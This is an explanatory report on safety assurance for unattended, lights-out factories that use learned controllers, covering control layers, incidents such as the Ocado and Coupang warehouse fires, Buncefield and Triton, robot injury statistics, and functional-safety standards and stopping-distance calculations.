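# Safety assurance for lights-out factories controlled by learned models

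## What a lights-out factory is and which risks remain

A lights-out factory, or dark factory, is a plant that runs with no workers on the production floor. The term also covers a single part of a plant, or a single shift, that runs this way. Machines load, process, move and often inspect the goods, while people plan the work, monitor it remotely and come in to repair machines. The idea dates from the 1980s, when manufacturers hoped that numerical control (the steering of machine tools by computer program) would allow uninterrupted production. High costs and immature sensors then stalled it for decades (Singh, 2026, *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*).

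Some plants now also let trained models set process conditions, plan work or move robots. Engineers wrote the older control programs as explicit rules that another engineer could read and check. A trained model has no such rules. Its behaviour comes from data or simulation, and testing is the main way to find out what it does in a given situation. Safety assurance, the work of showing with evidence that a plant is acceptably safe, is therefore difficult for two separate reasons: the floor is empty and the controller is hard to inspect. Few publicly documented plants combine the two. Most experience with empty floors comes from conventionally programmed machines, and some of the most concrete work on learned control comes from floors where people are still present.

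### Degrees of unattended operation

*Lights-out factory*, by the factory-software vendor Siemens, defines a full lights-out factory as one that runs with "zero human intervention onsite". It says single lights-out cells are more common than whole lights-out plants, and suggests a "lights-sparse" floor for manufacturers with many product variants.

A cell is one machine, or a few, with a robot to feed them. *e-Bot Cell proves itself at MAZAK* (2008) describes one that the machine-tool maker Mazak ran in its own British plant. A robot took castings of up to 140 kg from a stack and loaded them into a lathe, with a target of 720 unattended hours, or 30 days. Dave Simkin, the machining manager, said that the number "runs off the lips quite easily" until one considers everything that has to last that long. Cutting fluid runs low, worn tools need spares in the magazine, and the jaws that grip the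 workpiece sometimes need changing. The cell made 300 parts a month, but the article mentions no completed 720-hour run. The cell itself was unattended, but an operator stayed in the area for two shifts a day to run a second lathe.

Other plants clear workers from the floor for one shift at a time. At the Japanese machine-tool maker Okuma, according to the trade magazine Seisanzai Japan, operators make small batches by day and robots machine medium-sized batches by night. A small metal-parts firm described in *Sustainability Through Cognition Aware Safety Systems* (2021) planned a similar "ghost shift" for batches of more than 20 parts, with minimal staffing. If the system did not work properly, an employee had to fix the problem and restart it. A shift described as "unattended" can therefore still require a person to do some of the most dangerous work in the building.

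The best-known older example is FANUC, a Japanese maker of robots and machine controls. Its sheet-metal factory has produced cabinets for robot controllers since 2000, and in the first building robots did all the cutting, bending, welding and painting. FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* reports that in the early years parts handling was inefficient and minor stoppages remained a problem. For the renewed building, in operation since 2022, the stated goal is long running hours "with minimal staff" rather than with none. Kusuda (2008), in *Direct input and output system*, traced FANUC's concept of 720 hours of unattended production partly to a material-handling system that earlier accounts had overlooked. Lam (2025), in *No lights, no workers*, repeats a popular account from CNN Money that one FANUC plant ran unsupervised for up to a month in 2003 while its robots built about 50 more robots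 a day. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* now lists machining halls that can run unmanned through nights and weekends, but also assembly halls where workers and collaborative robots put heavy parts together.

In the most complete form, people run the whole production area from a control room elsewhere. *探访“黑灯工厂”* (武 and 洪, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes such an operation at the steelmaker Ansteel's ore-processing plant in Guanbaoshan. Two large ball mills, rotating drums in which loose balls grind the ore, run while inspection and sweeping robots move about the building, and staff control the entire process from a centre two kilometres away. *Ansteel embraces intelligent manufacturing* (Zhang and Wu, 2024) had earlier described the plant as able to run "almost unmanned". Engineers from the mine and two research institutes built a digital model of the workshop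 so that inspection could go on without people (盖, 刘 and colleagues, 2024, *基于数字孪生的关宝山选厂磨磁车间信息物理系统建立实践*). They also judged that condition monitoring for equipment like the workshop's was still at an early stage in China.

The other site Xinhua visited, a machine-tool workshop in Shenyang, falls somewhere between a night shift and a remotely run plant. At ten in the evening the reporters saw almost nobody. Automated vehicles carried workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms clamped them in place. The company has converted three workshops in this way. An AI system there raises an alarm when it detects open flame or smoking in key areas, which implies that people still come in.

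Neither site is good evidence about learned control. 武 and 洪 specify only these alarms as uses of AI at Shenyang. For the ore plant, they mention AI, big data and cloud computing but don't say which decisions the software makes.

### How common such plants are

Fully lights-out factories are rare, though nobody seems to have a reliable count. Nieves (2026), who heads a robotics company, allows in *The 'Dark Factory' Myth* that they may exist "in limited cases". In SupplyChainBrain's *Factories Minus People*, a manager at the consultancy Cognizant expects manufacturers to keep a mix of people and robots for another eight to ten years. In Singh's view, the convincing results come from high-volume work with little variety, such as a cell that makes the same part for weeks.

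Survey figures can make lights-out factories seem common. AMT's *Advancing Means Getting Ahead* (2026), from a US manufacturing-technology association, reports that 71% of the best-performing machine shops and 54% of the rest do lights-out or unattended machining. A shop that leaves only one lathe running over the weekend would presumably count. Gardner Business Media's *2025 MMS Custom Report Sample*, which describes the survey method, says the respondents were subscribers to a trade magazine and visitors to related websites. About nine in ten were job shops, which make parts to order.

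Forecasts of lights-out manufacturing have changed as vendors repeated them. In February 2021 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2025, 60% of manufacturers would have more than two completely lights-out processes. Dassault Systèmes' *Gartner Report* uses this prediction as advertising. *Autonomous Factories*, from another vendor, iFactory, credits Gartner with a much weaker forecast for a later date, that 60% will adopt "some form of lights-out manufacturing" by 2026. Gartner (2025) surveyed 128 manufacturing and supply-chain leaders and found that two-thirds of organisations were not pursuing the redesign that advanced automation needs.

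Self-assessments may also overstate how automated factories are. EY's *Automation trends in component manufacturing* reports on 341 component makers who placed themselves on a six-level scale with lights-out production at the top. Many chose levels 2 and 3, and the consultancy warns that some may have rated their most advanced line instead of their average. Elsewhere EY notes that repetitive automated work in electronics, car bodies and batteries is often confined to particular lines or night shifts. Claims about single plants also need care. Lam describes a Xiaomi phone factory as operating without anyone present, but the company's chief executive claimed only that automation covers all the "key processes". China's official tally of more than 56,000 basic-level "smart" factories, which 武 and 洪 cite, does not measure how many run without people.

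### The layers of control

All these plants, from the single cell upwards, use much the same layers of control equipment. The bottom layer consists of sensors, which measure quantities such as position, temperature and pressure, and actuators, the motors and valves that produce movement. A programmable logic controller (PLC) reads the sensors, runs a fixed program and sets the actuators many times a second. Monitoring software collects readings from many PLCs and shows them on screens. Scheduling software, in the layer above, assigns jobs to machines and vehicles. The remote operator watches the screens and can change targets, pause a line or call someone to the site.

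How much the operator sees depends on how well these layers connect. Eclipse Automation's *The State of Factory Automation in North America in 2026*, a vendor's survey of 606 managers at large firms, sorts the equipment into similar levels. Of the companies that had fully met their automation goals, 60% had completely integrated their automation with the process-monitoring level, compared with 24% of those with little or no success.

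The survey's levels do not include the safety controller, a separate, certified device that can override the ordinary controller. It carries out safety functions, actions that bring a machine to a safe condition or keep it there, such as stopping a robot when a gate opens. In *Robot Safety Monitoring using Programmable Light Curtains* (2024), for example, two optical devices monitored four robot arms in a manufacturing testbed. Each arm was surrounded by an invisible curtain that followed its movements, and any object that crossed the curtain triggered an immediate stop. In a production plant, such a safety function must also meet a reliability grade, called a safety integrity level or a performance level.

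A factory can use trained models at several levels of its control stack. A learned controller works beside or just above the PLC. It chooses valve positions, speeds or set points (target values for the PLC to hold) using a rule learned in training rather than an engineer's formula. In an ore mill, it might choose how much ore and water to feed in.

A robot policy is a trained model that maps camera images and other sensor readings to robot movements. It replaces the path a technician would otherwise program for one robot. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), robots with learned control grasped motors and inserted cables in real motor production, with workers present.

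A foundation-model planner belongs at the scheduling level. It is a large general-purpose model that turns a goal, such as finishing an order by morning, into a sequence of steps for machines. Amazon's DeepFleet, which AMT describes, is a similar set of foundation models, but it routes warehouse robots rather than planning production. Amazon calculates that it improves the robots' travel time by 10%. Bassetti's *Gartner Manufacturing Predicts* reprints a December 2025 forecast, which estimates that AI agents orchestrate 2% of key uses in production, quality and maintenance today and will orchestrate 10% in 2030, with people keeping the final approval.

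A model's level in the control stack affects how its errors spread. A faulty robot policy can drive one arm into a fixture within a fraction of a second. A faulty planner acts more slowly, and several layers stand between its output and any motion, but one bad plan can affect every machine in the hall. The safety controller limits the damage in both cases, but only from dangers its designers foresaw.

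### Hazards, safe states and uptime

Safety engineers use a few ordinary words in strict senses. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as a spinning lathe chuck or a tank of flammable fluid. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A safe state is the condition a safety function puts the machine in when something goes wrong. For many machines this means standing still with the power off. For a robot holding a 140 kg casting, the safe state also requires brakes and a grip that hold without electricity, because a gripper that opens when it loses power will drop the load. A furnace remains a hazard long after it is stopped because it stays hot.

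Designers often guard against one hazard with two or more protections, but the benefit depends on whether the protections fail independently. Suppose that a heat detector and a camera each miss one fire in a hundred. If the misses are unrelated, both devices miss one fire in ten thousand. If a shared power supply causes a tenth of each device's misses, both miss about one fire in a thousand, ten times as many. A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause disables several supposedly independent protections.

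Safety also differs from uptime, the share of time a plant spends producing. At FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory*, 13 groups of machines and robots run unmanned for long hours, so preventing minor stoppages is very important. When a vision sensor fails to detect a workpiece, the system repeats the step without stopping. This protects uptime and is usually harmless, but if the sensor failed because a casting had slipped, the second attempt could send the arm into the casting.

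Protective stops slow production. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* recorded the production of ten motors with workers nearby and replayed the data under different stopping rules. A monitor that used three-dimensional position data added an estimated 9% to production time, and a cruder stop-and-go rule added an estimated 23%. The sample was small, and the stops were simulated. An empty floor would avoid most of these stops, since nobody walks past. The remaining stops can last far longer, because a halted line may wait until someone drives to the plant. This gives an owner a reason to make alarms less sensitive.

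### Who can still come to harm

An empty floor keeps people away from dangerous machines for most of the day, which the trade show IMTS lists as a benefit in its guide to dark factories. But lights-out operation "does not eliminate human work" (*Physical AI*, 2026), and much of the work that remains on site is repairing machines and clearing jams. Maintenance staff reach past open guards into machines that may hold pressure or a suspended load, and that someone may restart remotely. A plant that is empty 99% of the time will not have 99% fewer injuries, because the most hazardous tasks are done in the remaining 1%.

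Conditions on the floor also affect these visitors. FANUC's *Servo Motor Parts Machining Factory* describes the company's older machining halls as harsh places where cutting-fluid mist spread widely. The company improved the ventilation in the hall that replaced them in 2024 to the standard of an ordinary assembly factory, which suggests that people still go in.

Firefighters may arrive at a building where no one can tell them what is burning or whether the robots still have power, and fires in automated warehouses have already proved difficult for crews to fight. Smoke, gas and polluted water can reach neighbours even if no one is working inside. Fire can also damage the plant itself, and a worn tool may spoil parts all night. If inspection misses the defect, a customer receives the faulty parts.

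The largest loss from removing workers is in hazard detection. *SafeGuard ASF* (2026) notes that factories have traditionally relied on human observation for the first response to hazards such as fires, gas leaks, overheating equipment and structural failures. The paper proposes humanoid robots as a remedy, which is an incentive to emphasize the gap, but the gap is real. A passing worker can smell hot insulation or hear a bearing grind, and press the emergency stop. Few designers list that worker as a safety function, so a plant can lose this protection without any change to its drawings.

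Remote staff replace only part of the monitoring that workers on the floor provided. EY's *From advanced automation to smart factories* observes that engineers who once walked the floor must now read data instead of physical cues and trust their instruments. A worker on the floor can smell or hear a fault without relying on the plant's wiring, power supply or software. A remote operator often depends on the same sensors and network as the controller, so a temperature sensor that drifts low misleads both, a common-cause failure. Software that predicts faults does not replace workers on the floor by itself. Many installations can only report problems, Singh notes, and cannot act on the equipment, so someone has to be awake to read the warning. A smouldering cable that a night worker would have smelled within minutes can keep heating until a detector responds and someone reaches the building.

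## What incidents in highly automated plants show

There seems to be no public investigation of a serious accident in a fully lights-out factory. The closest records come from automated warehouses, a fuel depot and a petrochemical plant, all of which had people on site. No investigator has publicly blamed a learned controller for any of them. These incidents are relevant because an unattended plant relies on the same protections that failed in them: fire detectors, level gauges, alarms, sprinklers and safety controllers.

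### Andover, 2019

The British online supermarket Ocado ran a highly automated warehouse at Andover in Hampshire. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *OCADO FIRE CONTRIBUTORY FACTORS* (2019) describes two storage blocks in the building, called grids, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. Hundreds of robots drove over the top of the grids and picked groceries from them. The grids had none of the forklift aisles that keep racks apart in an ordinary warehouse, and their designers had not intended people to go inside.

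Two systems protected the building against fire. An air-sampling system, which tests the air for traces of smoke, should have given early warning. Sprinklers designed by the insurer FM Global should then have controlled the fire until the fire service arrived.

Investigators used Ocado's camera footage to reconstruct the night of 5 February 2019. At 01:41 an electric arc started a fire while a robot was charging. A fault in the charging unit set light to the robot's plastic lid, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. The air-sampling system did not detect the fire as it was designed to, and an engineer saw it at 02:15, 34 minutes after it started. Ocado's engineers tried to put the fire out themselves instead of calling the fire service. The sprinklers came on at 02:26, but staff then turned them off for five minutes, and the fire grew significantly.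 When the staff realised it was still burning, they turned the water back on and called the emergency number, about 60 minutes after the fire started.

About half of that hour passed before anyone knew about the fire. A working detector could have removed most of that delay, but none of the delay after the fire was discovered. If the building had been empty, no engineer would have noticed flames at 02:15, and the sprinklers might have given the first sign of trouble 11 minutes later. But nobody would have been there to turn them off. It is uncertain whether uninterrupted water would have saved the warehouse, because the fire had already burned for 45 minutes among densely packed goods.

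Neither of the fire service's two reports explains why the air-sampling system missed the fire. A writer for the fire-safety trade site IFSEC Global, who has specified such systems for large warehouses, described lighting test fires in the least favourable positions before accepting an installation, a test that systems failed surprisingly often. The writer also noted that the Business Sprinkler Alliance had put the start of the fire at about 02:45. That is close to the time of the emergency call, so the alliance may have mistaken the time of the call for the time of ignition.

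The firefighters could not reach the burning goods. Neil Odin, Hampshire's chief fire officer, said the building was "not meant for humans", as Retail Week reported, and crews had to cut holes in the roof. Seven fire services tried hoses, foam and ultra-high-pressure lances over four days, with more than 300 firefighters at work at the peak. About 100 residents had to leave their homes for fear that a three-tonne cylinder of ammonia would explode. Four firefighters needed treatment for minor smoke inhalation, and the building was a total loss. Ocado put the cost at £110 million, according to Logistics Matters' *Ocado fire*, and the BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* reported that the company planned to cut 400 jobs.

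In July 2019 Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority called the five-minute shutdown a significant factor in the sprinklers' failure to perform as designed. Its follow-up in September, *PRESENTATION* (2019), concluded that after the late call and the shutdown, firefighters could not have prevented the total loss of the building. The fire service had an interest in both conclusions, because it was judging its own performance and its July report also asked the authority to reaffirm a policy in favour of sprinklers. The sequence of events is better supported, because it is based on camera footage and sprinkler data.

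Accounts conflict over whether the robots had stopped when firefighters went in. IFSEC Global traced the claim that they were still moving to an unnamed firefighter quoted in *The Times*, who said this hampered crews. Ocado maintained that a safety system immobilised the robots as soon as the fire alarm went off, and it made a legal complaint about the article. The fire service said it was unaware of the claim, and neither of its reports mentions moving robots. Even on Ocado's account, the robots stopped only when the alarm sounded. Automatic smoke detection had failed that night, so they could have kept driving around a fire for some time. At an unattended building, the remote-stop system would need to let crews confirm for themselves that the machines had stopped.

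Ocado later added local smoke detectors at its warehouses and removed the robots' plastic lids, which had no practical purpose. It also planned to add heat sensors to its room-temperature storage grids, as the chilled grids already had them. The company said it had used the first-generation charging units only at Andover.

### Erith, 2021

On 16 July 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Ocado's largest warehouse, in Erith, south-east London, and a fire followed. London Fire Brigade's *Fire at commercial property* (2021) records a call at 12:42. Around 800 staff had left the building by the time the brigade arrived. About 100 firefighters worked on the fire, which the brigade called "very deep seated", and had it under control at 02:17 the next morning, more than 13 hours after the call.

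The damage at Erith was far smaller than at Andover. Ocado said that the sprinklers had worked, according to Retail Systems' *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision*, and that the fire had damaged less than 1% of the grid, according to Retail Insight Network. It expected to reopen within days. Prompt evacuation and uninterrupted sprinklers may explain the outcome, but early discovery and luck may also have helped. The fire broke out around midday, with hundreds of people in the building, and the time between the collision and the call is not public.

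The collision is harder to learn from because Ocado does not appear to have published why the robots collided. The evidence for it is Ocado's own statement that the collision "appears" to have caused the fire, quoted in Logistics Manager's *three amrs collide resulting in fire at ocado erith warehouse*. The brigade's notice listed the cause as still under investigation. Bateman (2021), in *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders*, called the fire a side-effect of the company's focus on automation, which leaves open whether the robots collided because of a routing error, a lost radio signal or a broken wheel. Each of these would need a different remedy, and only a routing error could involve a learned model.

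### Coupang Incheon, 2026

At Andover the fire grew while the sprinklers were off, but a fire at a warehouse of the South Korean retailer Coupang in Incheon spread even though the sprinklers and fire shutters operated in its early stage, according to the newspaper Edaily's *인천 쿠팡센터, 스프링클러·방화셔터 작동했지만 연소 확대 못막아* (2026). The Incheon fire started at 06:54 on Saturday 18 July 2026, on the sixth floor of an eight-storey building with 299,000 square metres of floor space. All 121 people inside got out by themselves, as 박 (2026) reported in *61시간 만에 큰불 잡은 인천 쿠팡센터…원인·피해 조사 본격화(종합)*.

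The shelving is a likely explanation, since goods on the sixth floor stood on three-tier racks. In *Coupang logistics center fire exposes warehouse safety risks* (Jung, 2026), Lee Yong-jae, a professor of fire protection, says that a single warehouse floor can have a ceiling 10 metres high with goods stacked all the way up. Sprinklers at the top may then detect a fire and release water that never reaches the boxes burning deep in the stack. Checking that the valves open and water flows would not reveal this problem.

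As the racks burned, some shelves collapsed and blocked the way in. Commanders raised the response level at 09:15 and again at 12:25, and called in crews from other regions at 15:15, more than eight hours after the fire began. They withdrew crews from the building for a time because they feared it would collapse. About 200 residents stayed in temporary shelters. Firefighters took 61 hours to bring the fire under control, and two needed treatment for smoke inhalation or exhaustion.

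Early coverage concentrated on the warehouse's robots. Hundreds of them were on the fifth floor, and their lithium-ion batteries together had about the capacity of 20 electric cars. According to *Factory automation, lithium batteries present new fire safety challenges* (Lee, 2026), crews made keeping the fire away from that floor one of their top priorities and largely succeeded. Lee Young-ju, a fire-safety professor, cautioned that the fifth-floor batteries were a very small amount compared with everything else in the building that could burn.

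The investigation pointed to a battery, though probably not one in a robot. 서울신문's *쿠팡 32물류센터 화재 합동감식…화재원인 추정 배터리 등 수거* (2026) reported that on 28 July experts from ten agencies examined a sixth-floor mezzanine and removed household goods containing batteries. In October investigators judged that the fire had probably begun with thermal runaway, a chain reaction in which a battery heats itself until it burns, but the evidence was too badly charred to establish the exact cause. They put the damage at 114 billion won, according to 서울신문's *109시간 불·1140억 피해…‘쿠팡 화재’ 배터리 발화 추정* (2026). The police found no breach of the rules on fire equipment and closed the case.

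A contractor hired by Coupang had found 25 deficiencies when it inspected the building's fire equipment in February and March (전, 2026, *초진 '61시간' 쿠팡 물류센터, 올해 자체점검서 25건 지적*). This need not contradict the police, since Coupang may have corrected the faults before July. The building could also comply with the law and still have weak protection. South Korea's National Fire Agency tightened its warehouse standards in 2024 to require more stored water and higher-capacity sprinklers in new buildings, but most existing warehouses, including the one in Incheon, are exempt.

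After the fire, the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport said it would review the safety rules for large logistics sites, where automation has expanded and companies store goods more densely. It promised that a joint task force of agencies and experts would draw up measures after the investigation. Experts quoted by Lee want separate charging areas, measures against thermal runaway and emergency procedures written for automated buildings. Lee Duck-hwan, a chemistry professor, suggested keeping a large water tank on site and training workers to throw a burning battery into it, which a machine would have to do on an unattended floor.

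### Buncefield, 2005

A plant can also lose its protection because an instrument shows a normal reading when conditions are abnormal. This happened on 11 December 2005 at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, where supervisors monitored the storage tanks on a screen. *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), a report by the British regulators who investigated the accident, describes the sequence. During the night a pipeline was filling a large tank with petrol. Shortly after 03:00 the tank's level gauge stuck, so the screen showed a steady level while the petrol continued to rise.

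The tank had several high-level alarms, but they all took their reading from the stuck gauge, so none sounded. A separate switch near the top of the tank should have shut off the flow whatever the gauge showed. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The contractor who installed the switch had not understood what the padlock was for and had not fitted it, so the switch could not work.

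Petrol began to spill from the top of the tank at about 05:40, and more than 250,000 litres escaped. The staff learned of the vapour cloud from tanker drivers and passers-by, not from instruments. At 06:01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firefighting water pump. The cloud exploded almost at once, probably ignited by a spark from the pump. The explosion injured 43 people but killed no one, and the fire burned for days.

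The supervisors could have intervened at any time in the two and a half hours before the overflow if they had known the true level. But people elsewhere controlled the pipeline, and the pipeline's flow rose sharply without the supervisors' knowledge at about 05:50, when the tank was already overflowing. The gauge had stuck 14 times since August, and staff had got used to freeing it instead of finding out why it stuck. Buncefield is a clear example of a common-cause failure. The tank had a gauge, several alarms and an independent switch, but everything except the switch depended on one instrument, and nobody had confirmed that the switch could operate.

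The stuck gauge would have misled a learned controller too. Comparing the tank's measured level with the measured flow would have revealed the fault, because the level cannot stay constant while petrol flows in and none flows out. Anomaly-detection software can make such comparisons if its designers connect it to both measurements.

### Triton, 2017

The switch at Buncefield failed by accident, but in 2017 intruders attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia with malicious software that researchers named Triton. The security firm FireEye investigated and reported its findings that December in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"*. Some of the controllers entered a safe state and shut the process down, which led the owner to investigate. FireEye judged that the attackers caused the shutdown by mistake while developing the ability to do physical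 damage.

Separate hardware for ordinary control and safety gave the Saudi plant good protection against random faults but not against a deliberate attack. Engineers treat the two controllers as independent barriers because a fault in one should leave the other intact. That reasoning covers worn parts and programming errors, but it doesn't hold if an intruder can reach both controllers through connected computers. The intruder could then create a dangerous condition and disable the response to it.

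*The inside story of the world's most dangerous malware* (Sobczak, 2019) reported that a safety controller had also shut down part of the plant in June, two months earlier, but the people who examined it blamed an equipment fault. Staff had good reason to suspect a malfunction first, because malfunctions are common and attacks on safety controllers were then unknown. An error by a learned controller could also be mistaken for an equipment fault.

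Triton is relevant to lights-out plants because remote operation needs network connections. If the link that carries an operator's commands also gives access to the safety controller, the plant loses some of the independence that its safety calculations assume. There is also no one on the floor who can walk to a machine and cut its power by hand as a last resort.

### Deaths and injuries from robots

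Single incidents don't show how often robots kill people or in what circumstances. The best-known American figures come from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the national census of fatal work injuries for keywords related to robots and found 41 deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of the deaths. In 78% of the cases, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, and many of those accidents happened during maintenance.

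Unattended plants still need maintenance, so taking production workers off the floor would prevent few deaths of this kind. A technician's safety depends on entry control, the locks and procedures that keep a machine from moving while someone is within its reach.

The count of 41 is probably too low, because a keyword search for "robot" and similar words misses accidents whose descriptions call the robot a "machine" or an "arm". Calculating a risk per robot or per hour of work would also require data on how many people worked near robots. The study period ended before factories began using trained robot policies, so the results describe conventionally programmed machines.

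*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) is a more recent count that covers injuries rather than deaths. It identified 77 robot accidents among the severe injuries that employers reported to OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents, with 66 injuries, mostly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, with 27 injuries, mostly broken legs. The mobile-robot accidents are particularly relevant because lights-out plants use these robots to carry parts between machines. These data are incomplete too, because they come only from states where federal OSHA enforces the rules.

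### Why incidents with learned controllers may go unrecorded

No public record from 2025 or 2026 appears to document harm that investigators traced to a learned controller or robot policy in a production plant. This is only weak evidence that such systems are safe, because few plants use them and most that do keep conventional safety functions and human supervision. Accident reporting rules would also not cover many of the expected failures.

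Employers usually have to report an incident only if someone is hurt, so reporting systems record fewer failures when fewer people are on the factory floor. American employers must tell OSHA about a death within eight hours, and about an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. If a robot policy drives an arm into a machine in an empty hall, none of these duties applies, even if the damage is expensive and the arm could easily have hit a technician the day before. British rules also cover some dangerous events that hurt nobody, including a fire that stops work for more than 24 hours, but a near miss that stops a line for ten minutes would still go unreported.

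Even when a report exists, it may not identify the type of controller. Accident records describe the injury and the object that caused it, and an investigator may not know or ask whether a person wrote the robot's program or a computer learned it from data. The effects of a bad set point from a learned controller can look like those of a worn valve or a poor batch of material. Investigators can tell these causes apart only if the plant logged the model's inputs and outputs.

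Companies also have reasons to keep the details private, such as the risk of a liability claim. Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority openly weighed the public interest in the Andover findings against Ocado's commercial interests. It decided to publish them, but noted that this could affect its future relationships with other companies. The Andover fire burned for four days and forced people from their homes. There would be far less pressure to publish findings about a smaller failure inside a factory.

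Databases built from news reports fill some of the gaps but introduce their own errors. The AI Incident Database lists the Erith fire as *Incident 126* and describes Ocado as the alleged developer and user of an AI system that harmed Ocado itself. The public evidence establishes that robots collided, but not that a trained model made a mistake. Such a database can therefore include accidents in which learning played no part and omit learned-system failures that the press never reported.

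The table sorts the cases by the protection that failed. "Stopping" covers both halting a machine and halting the spread of a fire.

| Case | Protection that failed | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Andover, 2019 | Detection, then stopping | The air-sampling system missed the fire; staff called for help late and turned the sprinklers off for five minutes |
| Erith, 2021 | Stopping | Three robots collided before any control halted them; the sprinklers then worked |
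| Coupang Incheon, 2026 | Stopping | Sprinklers and fire shutters operated but did not contain the fire |
| Buncefield, 2005 | Detection and independence | The alarms relied on one stuck gauge, and the separate switch could not work |
| Triton, 2017 | Independence | Intruders reached the safety controllers that should have limited the damage from any other failure |
| US robot deaths, 1992–2017 | Control of entry | Robots moved under their own power while people were within reach, in many cases for maintenance |

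## How conventional safety functions are designed and rated

The tank at Buncefield had an independent shut-off switch and the warehouse at Andover had smoke detection, but neither worked when it was needed. Functional safety is the discipline of making such protections work despite faults. Its basic standard, IEC 61508, applies to every industry. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) quotes the standard's definition of a safety function, which ties each function to one specific hazardous event. For example, a function that stops a robot when a gate opens does not protect against a fire in the same cell.

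Three narrower standards use the same method. IEC 61511 covers process plants such as refineries, while IEC 62061 and ISO 13849-1 cover machinery. A factory with robots and furnaces may need standards from both fields, but their calculations differ. For example, the machinery guidelines from IEC (2024) leave out layer-of-protection analysis, which process engineers commonly use to decide how reliable a safety function must be.

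### From risk assessment to validation

Under all four standards, engineers assess the risk, specify a safety function, set its required rating, build it and validate it. IFA (2017), a guide from the German institute for occupational safety, explains these steps for machinery. The designer first tries to remove the hazard by changing the machine. If that isn't enough, the designer specifies a safety function by stating what triggers it, what the machine must do and how fast, what happens if the power fails, and what must be true before a restart.

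The required performance level (PL) depends on how severe the injury could be, how often or how long someone is exposed, and whether the person could get out of the way. For a death or an irreversible injury, the usual chart starts at PL c, then adds one level if exposure is frequent or long and another if escape is scarcely possible. A robot arm that could crush someone and moves too fast to avoid therefore needs PL d if people rarely go near it and PL e if they often do.

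Each level corresponds to a range of PFHD, the average probability per hour that the safety function fails dangerously. Safety integrity levels (SILs) for machinery are also based on PFHD, so engineers can convert between the two scales (Phoenix Contact, *EN IEC 62061 updated*).

| Performance level | PFHD, per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
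| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

Many safety functions in process plants act less than once a year, so engineers rate them by the probability that they fail when needed. SIL 1 means a failure probability between one in ten and one in a hundred, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

The bands in the table come from the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, which a 2023 edition has replaced. According to IBF Solutions, after 15 May 2027 machines that follow the 2015 edition will no longer be legally presumed to meet the EU's safety requirements.

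### Failures with a rate and faults without one

PFHD measures random hardware failures. A contactor, the heavy switch that cuts power to a motor, wears a little each time it operates, and eventually its contacts may weld shut. Nobody can predict when a particular contactor will fail, but a manufacturer can test many of them and publish a failure rate.

Systematic faults, such as a wrong specification, a software error or a part unsuited to its surroundings, have no such rate. A systematic fault is present from the moment someone makes the mistake, and it causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. The missing padlock at Buncefield was a systematic fault, and it made the switch useless however low the switch's failure rate was.

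Adding a second, identical device gives little protection against such faults. In IFA's example, one power surge can disable two standard programmable controllers that back each other up. The remedies are mostly careful working methods, such as having someone outside the project check the specification, controlling changes and testing the finished system. Using two different kinds of hardware also helps, since they are less likely to share a flaw. An engineer can check that a company took these measures but cannot convert them into a failure probability per hour. Trained models are hard to rate partly for the same reason.

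A PL therefore requires both an acceptable PFHD and evidence of sound engineering. The contents list of the current ISO 13849-1, *Safety of machinery* (2023), has separate entries for validating the specification, the software and the measures against systematic failures.

### Stopping a robot before someone reaches it

Suppose a robot works behind an opening guarded by a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anything crossing it. The robot must stop before the person who crossed the beams can reach it. The traditional formula for the distance between curtain and hazard is

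S = K·T + C

where K is the person's speed, T is the time from detection to standstill, and C is an allowance for how far a hand can reach through the beams before the curtain reacts. At a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s and a stopping time of 0.5 s, the person covers 800 mm. The allowance is 8(d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. For a 30 mm object it is 128 mm, so the curtain must stand at least 928 mm from the robot's reach.

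The standard behind this formula, ISO 13855, changed on 21 November 2024, according to SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025). Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the new version as S = (K × T) + DDS + Z. The 800 mm stays the same, but DDS replaces C and accounts for reaching over, through or under the beams. Z is a new supplement for effects such as measurement error and weakening brakes. A designer who measures T on a new machine must use the longest of ten measurements. If software can vary the robot's speed or load, those measurements need to cover the worst combination the software allows.

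The 2024 edition also covers hazards that move towards the person, such as the mobile robots in many lights-out plants. Suppose a transport robot approaches the opening at 1,000 mm/s, takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes to a stop in 0.4 s. It travels 100 mm before it starts braking and 200 mm while braking, so the designer must add another 300 mm of separation.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the stopping time for a walking robot in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres. The light curtain reacted in 11 milliseconds and the safety controller took 15 to 40. The robot itself needed between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to come to a stable stand, partly because a two-legged machine falls over if it loses power. The paper puts the worst case at about 1.1 seconds. A person walks 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the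 shorter side of the cell.

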